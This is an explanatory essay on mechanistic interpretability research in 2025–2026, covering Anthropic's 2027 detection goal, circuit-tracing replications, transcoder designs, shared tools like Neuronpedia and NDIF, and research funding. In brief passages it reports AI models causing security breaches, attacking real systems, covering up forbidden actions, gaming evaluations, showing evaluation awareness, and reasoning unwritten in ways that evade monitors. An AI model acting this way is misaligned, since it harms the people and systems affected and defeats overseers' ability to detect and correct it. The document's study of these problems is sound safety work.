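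Peer review has suffered along with the papers. The software flagged at least some text as AI-written in half of the 2026 reviews, and the full text in 17%. Among 24 heavily AI-written papers that had both AI-written and human-written reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. If the field adds researchers, it will also need more people who can judge the quality of results, and the workshop is already short of them.

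The academic hostility Amodei complained of seems to have been short-lived. The workshop did not run at ICML in 2025, which fits the rejection he had heard about. But *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third edition, reports that the NeurIPS edition that year attracted over 600 people. The workshop returned to ICML the next summer. The organisers planned its programme around the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, so the argument over DeepMind's change of direction was now on the academic agenda.

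The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team posts its work, lists 18 items for the first eleven months of 2025, up from 13 for all of 2024. The items range from long papers to notes of a few paragraphs, so the count is a weak measure of effort.

Investors' and rivals' interest is easier to see. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, from November 2026, reports that OpenAI's staff scrambled over the summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. A companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work and that the talks covered a partnership as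 well as a purchase. OpenAI has since announced that Goodfire will be one of its embedded assessors.

A price above $5 billion shows how much OpenAI might pay for this expertise, not how much the world spends on producing it. A purchase would have moved Goodfire's researchers to a new employer. It might have drawn more people into the field later, because high prices attract founders and students, but it could also have made Goodfire's findings harder for OpenAI's competitors to get.

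Amodei's essay clearly had some influence on how people talk, but it is less clear how much of this growth it caused. In its own essay, Goodfire quotes and agrees with his line about a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic's investment in startups can also count as the company following its own advice, although Amodei described it as already under way.

The other developments have better explanations than the essay. The workshop began before it was published, and Arditi and colleagues note that the major AI conferences have all been growing roughly exponentially, helped by tools that make papers easier to write. OpenAI's leaders were talking to Goodfire while their staff were dealing with security breaches. Amodei had asked DeepMind to put in more resources, but DeepMind announced a change in what its team works on, which doesn't show whether the team grew. The essay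 may have prepared some of these people to act, but security incidents at the companies look like the stronger cause.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The capability it described in February 2026 fell well short of that. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6, and the company thought this would probably have exposed a misaligned goal if the model pursued it across a broad range of situations. It did not expect them to find misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, unless they happened to study those contexts. A model that behaves badly only for certain users, or only with access to certain systems, could therefore go undetected.

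The monitoring of Mythos Preview two months later was broader, but it also couldn't show whether the tools catch most problems, because it produced a collection of the problems they caught and no count of those they missed. Planting flaws in a model is the natural way to measure how many the tools miss, which is one reason to repeat the auditing game on stronger models.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Presumably it would have had less reason to raise the rating if its tools already detected most problems.

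On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models think. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words, and on finding the causes of misbehaviour that has already happened, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

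This resembles DeepMind's change a year earlier and could be read as an admission that the original programme was too slow. It may still bring the 2027 goal closer, because the goal was always to detect problems, which doesn't require a complete account of the model. However, much of the new work explains incidents after they occur. Finding out why a model attacked a real system is valuable, but meeting the goal requires finding the tendency to do so beforehand.

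Anthropic's goal is also getting harder to reach. In February, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that Opus 4.6 had to write out its reasoning to do anything complicated, and could reason only in a limited way about anything it left out of the text. By December, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, there are more problems that only interpretability could catch, and catching most of them gets harder. Anthropic is very unlikely to reach its goal by the start of 2027, and to reach it by the end of that year it would need to progress much faster than it has since April 2025.

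## What does interpretability gain from many independent groups?

If Anthropic's own team is unlikely to reach its 2027 goal in time, it matters whether other groups would speed the work up or mostly repeat it. There are four reasons to expect them to help. Different groups may be able to work on separate parts of the open problems at the same time. A finding about one company's model may not be true of another's. Companies have an interest in what they report about their own models, so someone else should check. And a group using a different method could catch mistakes that everyone using the same method would make.

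Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas result, is a good test of all four because researchers at four other organisations started using it within five months and published their findings.

### How the problems divide

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the problems the field had yet to solve. More than two dozen researchers from about twenty companies, nonprofits and universities contributed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and some contributors may not agree with everything in the paper.

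The list covers methods, applications, and the field's place in policy and society. It describes two kinds of method. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart, guess what each part does, and test the guess. In concept-based work, they start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for the part of the network that represents it, for example with a probe. The applications include monitoring a model for dangerous reasoning, changing its behaviour, predicting what it will do in new situations, and extracting knowledge that people don't yet have, for instance about how proteins fold.

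Applications are the easiest part of interpretability research to divide among independent groups. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies circuit analysis to models of single cells, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process images as well as text. Deciding whether a feature in a cell model matches real biology takes some knowledge of biology, which few people who study language models have.

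The steps of reverse engineering are harder to separate because each depends on the one before. A group can still specialise in one step if others share their results in a standard form. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) takes attribution graphs as given and proposes a way to sort their features into labelled groups with less human labour.

But whoever works on a later step inherits the faults of the earlier ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's method and its largest gap. The method's graphs treat attention as fixed, so they show what information moved between words but not why. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it chose B, 1945. The graph showed little more than a feature for words that follow "(b)", and nothing about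 how the model identified B as the correct answer. Better labels would not have supplied that missing information. So the problems can be divided, though less cleanly than a list of them suggests.

### Two kinds of transcoder, and a score

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer contains a block of neurons that a transcoder can stand in for. The features of a per-layer transcoder read what goes into one layer and predict what that layer's neurons put out. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature still reads at one layer but contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the lists of active features at the first three layers, the predictions for the third layer's output are

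per-layer: *y*₃ = *W*₃₃*a*₃

cross-layer: *y*₃ = *W*₁₃*a*₁ + *W*₂₃*a*₂ + *W*₃₃*a*₃

where *W*₁₃, for instance, is a table of learned numbers that carries features from layer 1 to the output of layer 3. Every pair of layers needs its own table, so cross-layer transcoders take far more memory.

In return, cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than per-layer ones. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the puzzle "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer graph reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the real model does build up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the graph leaves out those steps.

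The team also wanted to know how much of a graph rests on features and how much on uninterpretable error nodes. They scaled the arrows into each point so that their strengths add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix *A*. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the influence that travels over two steps, *A*³ gives three steps, and so on, so the influence over paths of every length is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

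where *I* is the identity matrix. Every path begins either at a word of the prompt or at an error node. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that begins at the prompt:

replacement score = prompt influence ÷ (prompt influence + error influence)

On an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features each, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoder scored 0.37. So almost two thirds of the influence in the per-layer version came from points that nobody could explain.

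### What other groups reproduced

In May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced code that works on open-weight models. In the five organisations' joint post that August, Lindsey and colleagues reported that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings on small models, though some components were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Google's Gemma-2 2B. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. When they suppressed the Texas features and amplified the California ones, "Austin" fell to 9% and "Sacramento" rose to 30%, making it the most likely next word. They also tried the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). Gemma normally continued in Spanish, but when they suppressed the features for Spanish, it switched to English and wrote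 about the Boston Celtics.

Their Dallas result also helps explain why *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* described Gemma's answer differently. Anthropic's method finds a Texas step in Gemma too, so the difference probably comes from the method, not the model.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a behavior that researchers already understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, tends to complete the date with a later year. In 2023 Michael Hanna and two co-authors had traced this to particular neurons, which suppress earlier years and promote later ones. Goodfire wrote its own code, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, and found features that do much the same, without the original study's laborious experiments.

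It also found some features that looked wrong or too narrow. One influential feature favoured smaller numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another affected the answer only when the starting year ended in 11, so it looked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. Goodfire had chosen its features from a single prompt, which may partly explain these problems.

### Which variants worked, and which didn't

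According to Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, four teams divided eleven transcoder designs among themselves. The main results on GPT-2 were:

| Design or change | How it differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | Features write to their own layer and all later ones | Generally beat per-layer transcoders, even with equal numbers of parameters |
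| Per-layer transcoder with a skip connection | A simple shortcut runs alongside the features | Copied each layer's output more accurately, but usually with no better replacement score |
| Incremental cross-layer transcoder | Features share output tables, which saves memory | About as good as per-layer; with a skip connection, about as good as cross-layer |
| Fine-tuning the whole stand-in | Extra training to match the model's final predictions | Closer predictions, lower replacement score |

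Lindsey and colleagues suspect that skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. Skip connections did seem to help somewhat on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, so even the ranking of designs changed a little between two small models.

The fine-tuning result is the most instructive. The team trained the stand-in further to bring its predictions closer to the original model's, hoping that it would also capture more of the real computation. The divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so error nodes accounted for slightly more of the explanation. The drop is small and comes from one design on one model, and the team thought that a different balance of training goals might have worked. Still, a stand-in can evidently imitate a model better without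 explaining it any better, and a group that tracked only the divergence would have counted this as progress.

Training recipes don't always work on a different model either. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to image generators. On one generator, its transcoders had between 137 and 584 active features for each piece of the image. On another, almost the same recipe gave between 867 and nearly 3,000, far too many for a simple explanation. The second model's features were about ten times weaker, so the training penalty meant to keep most of them inactive had less effect.

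### The missing helix

The joint post's most serious negative result concerns addition. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix, which climbs as the numbers grow and completes a turn at regular intervals, such as every ten. A model can add by rotating around the helix, like a hand moving around a clock face. On a dial marked from 0 to 9, moving six steps from 0 and then nine more ends at 5, the last digit of 36 + 59.

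Circuit tracing missed the helix and found lookup-table features instead. Each covers one kind of combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues explain that training encourages a transcoder to preserve information but not its geometry, so it can "shatter" a single curve into many pieces. The pieces give the right answer, and researchers can confirm their effects by switching them on and off. But someone with only the graphs would learn a long list of special cases and miss the rule that connects them.

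Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic discussed the helix in March and treated the two accounts as complementary. Goodfire suggested looking into it after its own work on GPT-2, and by August the joint post described it as a limitation of the method. Anthropic also followed up on its own, with a July note on how transcoders go wrong and an October study of the geometry behind a counting task.

Even so, the helix is the strongest evidence for having rival methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers rather than from features and the connections between them. More groups could have repeated circuit tracing for years without finding the curve, because their transcoders would all have had the same blind spot.

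Something similar happened with plain neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons performed much worse than both kinds of transcoder. In work on Llama published the following year, Arora and colleagues changed where in each layer they read the neurons and how they calculated influence, and got circuits as sparse and as faithful as those from sparse autoencoders. They didn't compare neurons with Anthropic's best transcoders, so this doesn't settle which of those two is better.

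### What Anthropic would probably have missed

Anthropic could have done much of this alone. Anyone can download GPT-2 and Gemma, the company already knew that cross-layer transcoders outperformed per-layer ones, and testing eleven designs mainly takes staff time.

A company with plenty of storage would have had less reason to find out how little hardware others need to train a transcoder, and might never have checked whether shuffling the training data is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues reported significantly worse results when they didn't shuffle. Shuffling normally means storing the model's activity first, which takes more than 130 terabytes for a billion words or word fragments passing through a small Llama model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit, wrote code for people with few processors that calculates the activity during training and therefore can't shuffle it. According to the joint post,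 training without shuffling was less stable but hardly changed the final result.

Anthropic also could not have shown by itself that other people can make the method work. The evidence that they can is good but not fully independent. Two of the four people who wrote circuit-tracer had also worked on the original paper, and the other two were on an Anthropic fellowship. Lin says that Anthropic also spent a lot of time helping other organisations understand and implement the method. This surely saved everyone months, but a replication is a weaker test when the method's inventors help with it. Goodfire and EleutherAI at least wrote their own code.

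More importantly, none of these groups checked Anthropic's claims about Claude. They had no access to Haiku's internals, so they tested the method on other models. Their success makes Anthropic's account of Haiku more believable without confirming any particular claim in it. Ameisen and colleagues did report failures. On their research model, even the largest stand-in chose the same next word as the original only half the time. When they disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, error nodes filled the graph and they couldn't trace why Haiku refused. But readers still depend on Anthropic to report such cases, and more outside groups wouldn't change that, because they couldn't check for themselves without access to Claude.

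### The price of many groups

The obvious drawback is duplication. EleutherAI, Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows had all written overlapping code by March 2026, when university researchers released *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing attribution graphs. Some of that effort was wasted. But a little duplication is useful, because if a bug in one library produces a false result, people using another library will probably fail to reproduce it. The eleven designs show that groups can also divide up work in advance when they talk to one another.

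Herding is a bigger problem, because it removes the main benefit of having many groups. Dozens of groups using the same tool may give little more protection against a shared mistake than one group does. The studies of cells, pictures and image generators all use transcoders, as does *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which looks for signs of faulty reasoning steps in attribution graphs. Transcoders are an understandable choice, since the code is free and the early results were striking.

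There are exceptions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an OpenAI model with sparse weights, in which most of the connections are absent from the start. It also reports that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai had extended Anthropic's graphs to show why attention moves information. The graphs had lacked this, which spoiled the question about the war. Contests can also give researchers a reason to try unusual methods, if they reward the ones that do well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest in which researchers entered competing methods for finding circuits and concepts, and the organisers scored them on a common benchmark.

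Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training data, they estimate 3,844 hours, or 18 times as much. For Haiku, they trained six times as many features as in the 9-billion-parameter estimate, on five times as much text. Nearly all the computation comes at the start, because any number of people can draw graphs with a transcoder once it is trained. This favours a large team inside a large company, but it also favours sharing, since ten small groups that use one transcoder need far less computing time than ten groups that each train their own.

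Small groups therefore study small models. A Texas step shows up in a model with 2 billion parameters, but an elaborate attempt to deceive an evaluator may not. Independent groups contribute most by testing methods, and much less by finding out what the newest models are doing.

### If AI agents do the research

All this assumes that skilled researchers are scarce, which may be changing. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to work on ten problems, such as deception, flattery and jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a way of training the model, and wrote it up. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half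 an hour on one processor, and the score went to a shared forum. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

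The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents working the full 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The 150 training runs add about 75 hours of processor time. Training one cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma would take roughly 50 times as long. If agents make ideas and labour this cheap, the supply of processors will limit interpretability research more than the supply of researchers.

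It's less certain that agents would do as well at interpretability. All ten problems came with benchmarks, so the agents always had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is harder to judge, and interpretability has no score that anyone fully trusts. For example, an agent told to reduce the divergence in the fine-tuning experiment would have reported a success.

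The agents also provide some evidence that pooling helps. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, so that the five agents working on flattery could no longer read one another's results, the share of the safety gap that they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. (Each figure comes from a single run, so this is only suggestive.) Variety seemed to matter less. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas didn't score higher, and on flattery 98% of their methods followed the same basic approach. That may be fine where a benchmark can identify the best method, but it would be a serious weakness in interpretability, where the helix went unnoticed until somebody took a different approach. If most groups use the same few AI models to do their research, they may be much less independent than they look.

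Cheap AI labour makes it easier for outsiders to start interpretability research, which Lin and colleagues write now often takes a few dollars and a good prompt. Zach Goldfine, who was still learning the field, built a tool that lets coding agents replicate published papers, and used it to draft a replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts across six open-weight models. The draft still needs checking, but in 2025 this kind of work occupied staff at several organisations. Soon anyone will be able to test cheaply whether a finding holds on other small models. Lin and colleagues also expect people who bring ideas from other fields to keep an advantage over agents for now. They mention Michael Kenney, a physical scientist who searched attribution graphs for recurring patterns with a technique from systems biology.

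The developers still gain more. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. No outside group could have run that experiment, because none had the early version. The large developers also own the processors, and an outsider who uses AI agents to check a company's claims will often rent those agents from that company or one of its rivals.

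## Which tools and models are shared, and who pays for them?

Outsiders depend on large companies for more than AI agents. To study a language model's internals, they need a model whose weights they can download. They usually also want a set of features already found in it, software for reading and changing its activity, and enough processors to run it. Free versions of all of these exist, though a different mix of companies, governments and charities pays for each.

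### The models

Neuronpedia hosts interpretability data from across the field, so the models it covers give a rough idea of what outsiders can easily study. In late November 2026 it listed 43, counting each size and version separately:

| Developer | Models listed | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 21 | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 |
| Alibaba | 12 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.6 |
| Meta | 3 | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 |
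| OpenAI | 3 | GPT-2 Small, gpt-oss-20b and a model of Python code |
| Allen AI | 2 | OLMo 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | V4 Flash |
| EleutherAI | 1 | Pythia |

More than three quarters of the models on the list come from Google and Alibaba, and none come from Anthropic. The developers have already paid to train these models, so researchers get them free but have little say in which ones are released. Most are small, and the largest apart from DeepSeek's is a Llama with 70 billion parameters.

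### Ready-made dictionaries

A trained sparse autoencoder or transcoder works as a dictionary of one model's features, and training one is expensive. The figure of more than 130 terabytes that Lindsey and colleagues gave for storing a model's activity covers a billion tokens (words or word fragments) and every layer of a Llama model with a billion parameters. The model has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token at each of them. If each number takes two bytes, and the researchers record both what enters a layer's neurons and what leaves them, as a transcoder requires, the total is

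10⁹ tokens × 16 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes × 2 recordings ≈ 131 terabytes

The finished dictionary is far smaller. With 16,384 features per layer, a transcoder's two tables of learned numbers, *W*₁ and *W*₂, take up 134 megabytes for each layer, or about 2 gigabytes for the whole model. Anyone who downloads a dictionary released by another group needs only those 2 gigabytes.

Few groups store the full recording. Most keep a rolling buffer of a million tokens or more, about 130 gigabytes at the same rate, and refill it when it runs out. This saves disk space, but they still have to run all the text through the model and train a dictionary. Using a released dictionary avoids both steps.

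Google DeepMind has given away the most. Its first Gemma Scope, in 2024, covered Gemma 2. The company's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces a successor for Gemma 3, reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, some 840 times as much as in the Llama example, and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The company believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of ten models, a base and a chat version in each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The standard dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and a few layers have versions with up to a million.

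Outsiders who use these dictionaries also depend on DeepMind's choices. DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders, which had generally beaten per-layer ones in the four teams' tests, for only the two smallest model sizes. Anyone who wants one for the 27-billion-parameter model has to pay for the training. DeepMind released transcoders both with and without skip connections, so other researchers can compare the two kinds on Gemma. It recommends using skip connections, which it calls "strictly beneficial", whereas the four teams had mostly found that they brought no gain in replacement score on GPT-2.

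A dictionary fits only one model, so somebody has to train new ones for each generation of models. When DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said it had given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. By late November 2026, the only Gemma 4 autoencoders among Neuronpedia's releases were by David Chanin, who develops tools for Decode Research, the small organisation that runs the site. Other companies have contributed dictionaries too. Alibaba published a set called Qwen Scope for its Qwen 3.5 models, and researchers at Meta published transcoders that work with circuit-tracer.

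Goodfire first offered its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B through its own online service. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* explains that the company removed about 3.5% of the features beforehand, because some never became active and others involved harmful material, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. Safety researchers might find the harmful features the most interesting, and Goodfire invited them to ask for the full set. Goodfire retired the service in February 2026, but outsiders could keep using the dictionary. The company had also released a dictionary for this model openly, as Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) reported in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and Neuronpedia had hosted Goodfire's dictionary since November 2025.

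### Software and borrowed processors

Researchers also need code that can pause a model partway through a computation, read or change the numbers at that point, and let it continue. TransformerLens, an early library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, does this by rebuilding models with access points in them. SAELens, from Decode Research, trains and runs sparse autoencoders. Circuit-tracer, which Hanna and colleagues wrote with Anthropic's support, draws attribution graphs.

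NNsight leaves the model as it is and defines the experiment separately. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *NNsight and NDIF* on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Three lines of code set three of the model's neurons to a high value while it processes "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's next output, for example from "truth" to "lie".

Because the experiment is separate from the model, a researcher can write it on a laptop and run it somewhere else. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the same team runs at Northeastern University in Boston, offers this as a service:

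1. A researcher writes an experiment in NNsight, which turns it into a file that describes each step.
2. NDIF runs those steps inside a model that it keeps loaded on its own processors.
3. NDIF sends back the numbers that the researcher asked to keep.

Several people's experiments can run on one copy of a model at once, so they share the cost of keeping it loaded. The US government pays for the service, and researchers use it free of charge. The National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern, and the processors belong to a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can use Llama 3.1 405B, which is far too large for most university laboratories to run, and the project reaches more than 100 universities and laboratories.

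Before NDIF, many researchers avoided large models even when they could download them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those from February 2023 onwards, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, even though much better open models were available. These figures are old, but large models are still hard to run because one with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of processor memory before anyone runs an experiment on it.

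The UK government's AI Security Institute provides a faster but less flexible tool, *vLLM-Lens*. It supports probes and steering (pushing a model's activity in a chosen direction). In its developers' test on a 30-billion-parameter model, it was about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, though they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computer. It ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter Chinese model, in under five minutes on 16 H100 processors.

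Shared benchmarks help researchers choose between these dictionaries. SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, scores sparse autoencoders on a common set of tests, and Neuronpedia hosts the results. Nobody knows a real model's true features, so tests on real models have no complete answer key. SynthSAEBench, which Lin and colleagues describe as part of SAELens, avoids this problem by using artificial data built from 16,000 known features. It can show exactly which features an autoencoder misses, if the artificial features are enough like real ones.

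### One site for competitors' work

Visitors to Neuronpedia can use a web browser to search for features, read the passages that activate them, turn the features up or down, and draw attribution graphs. By late November 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire and Fudan University's OpenMOSS team all had work on the site. Although the site was built around sparse autoencoders, it also hosts material from a Stanford study in which, according to its title, simple baselines outperform them at steering.

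Some of the work applies one company's methods to another's models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe an Anthropic tool made of two trained models. The first, an activation verbaliser like the one Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, describes a model's internal activity in English. The second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone, and its success gives a score for how much the description captured. Anthropic trained versions for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and each user can request 120 explanations an hour. The verbaliser sometimes invents things, and Lin and Chanin asked the community for a reliable benchmark that would be hard to game.

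Anthropic's newer method for reading the steps a model doesn't write out has spread further. By July 2026, Neuronpedia had ready-made versions for 36 open models. The spider example also works on Alibaba's Qwen.

The 7,000 attribution graphs that people had generated by August 2025 remain the clearest measure of how much the site is used. Later figures show that its collection has grown, but not that more people use it. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) listed 11 models and four terabytes of data in March 2025. In November 2026 the site had 43 models and more than five terabytes. An announcement that month also listed data on 8.6 million single neurons and 1.3 million explanations from the site's community.

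### Who keeps it running

Neuronpedia ran out of grant money in February 2024, and Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had created the site the previous summer, started paying for it himself. In Neuronpedia's funding appeal, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he said he was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, testing and fundraising. He asked for $250,000 for a year, including about $90,000 for taxes and $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. Two years later, OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, about 20,000 times what Lin had asked for.

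The Long Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, later rescued Neuronpedia with funding. The site's supporters now also include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, and OpenAI's former Superalignment team helped early on. Neuronpedia therefore takes money from a company whose work it displays, although it also displays competitors' work. In January 2025 it had no plans to make money. Decode also accepts public donations for the site and SAELens, but the only donor named on its donation page is Chanin, who develops SAELens.

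The software also depends on a few people. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, credit Chanin for SAELens, Michael Hanna for circuit-tracer, and Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Clément Dumas for NNsight and a companion tool. Neuronpedia relies on all of this software. When DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, the site could not yet draw attribution graphs for Gemma 3. It could by late January, after Hanna, Fiotto-Kaufman and Chanin had updated circuit-tracer. Lin's team was then still uploading descriptions of the features for some of the models. DeepMind had used 110 petabytes of storage on the dictionaries, but many outsiders could not make full use of them until a handful of people elsewhere had done this work.

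Maintaining shared tools takes time away from more visible work. Lin's team put most major changes to Neuronpedia on hold for two months in early 2025 to tidy and document the code for release. His team could not keep up with requests for collaboration, so he hoped other researchers would then add their own features. Checking software for mistakes also benefits everyone but earns little credit. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that his team compared its new engine with other tools on more than 50 models and found several wrong outputs in the others, which it helped correct. Those errors could have led researchers using the tools to publish false results through no fault of their own.

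NDIF has more secure funding, but its grant ends in April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record. The government had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. If nobody renews the grant, the NNsight code will still be free to download, but researchers will need their own processors to run it on a large model.

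### Chinese models and closed models

The three largest models in the *vLLM-Lens* speed tests are all Chinese: DeepSeek V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The developers of vLLM-Lens wanted to support such models partly because of a 2026 study by Read and colleagues, which found that GLM-5 gamed its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 was aware of being evaluated. Smaller models did not show the same phenomenon. Anthropic had to search for this kind of awareness in Mythos Preview itself because nobody else had the weights, but outsiders could search for it in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot had published the model. Goodfire has also adapted its tools to Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter Moonshot model.

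Independent research on large models now relies heavily on a few Chinese companies, which could stop publishing weights at any time. Researchers also learn most about those companies' models. An American developer can fairly reply that its own model was trained differently, and outsiders cannot check whether the difference matters.

Open weights don't guarantee access either. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) reported in July that Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone may download the model, but even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. The strongest machine NDIF offers, according to a copy of its *Cracking open AI's black box*, has eight H200 processors with about 1.1 terabytes between them, so NDIF would need more than that one machine to run Kimi K3.

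The strongest closed models remain off limits to nearly everyone outside the companies that make them. A developer could give outside researchers access to its own closed model through a service like NDIF, where researchers send their experiments to the model and the weights stay where they are. The developer would have to restrict what the experiments sent back, because code that can read every number in a model could also be used to copy it.

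For now, outsiders study the internals of closed models through individual arrangements, such as Ryan Greenblatt's access at Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire and three other assessors may allow more of this work.

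## Do competing developers do too little safety research?

Outsiders can rarely look inside closed models, so most interpretability research on the newest systems has to come from the companies that build them. Those companies probably do less of it than would be best for them as a group, and much less than would be best for everyone else. This is an old problem in economics, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works and how much its size depends on the assumptions.

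### Four firms and one pool of research

Suppose there are four identical AI firms. A firm that can use X units of safety research gains 10√X from fewer accidents and more reliable products, and each unit costs 1 to produce. Each extra unit helps less than the one before. The first 25 units are worth 50 to a firm, and the next 25 only about 21. For a firm that can already use X units, one more adds about 5/√X, the derivative of 10√X.

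Now let the firms publish everything, so that all four can use whatever any of them produces. A firm that considers only its own gain will pay for another unit as long as the unit adds more than it costs. It stops when

5/√X = 1, so √X = 5 and X = 25

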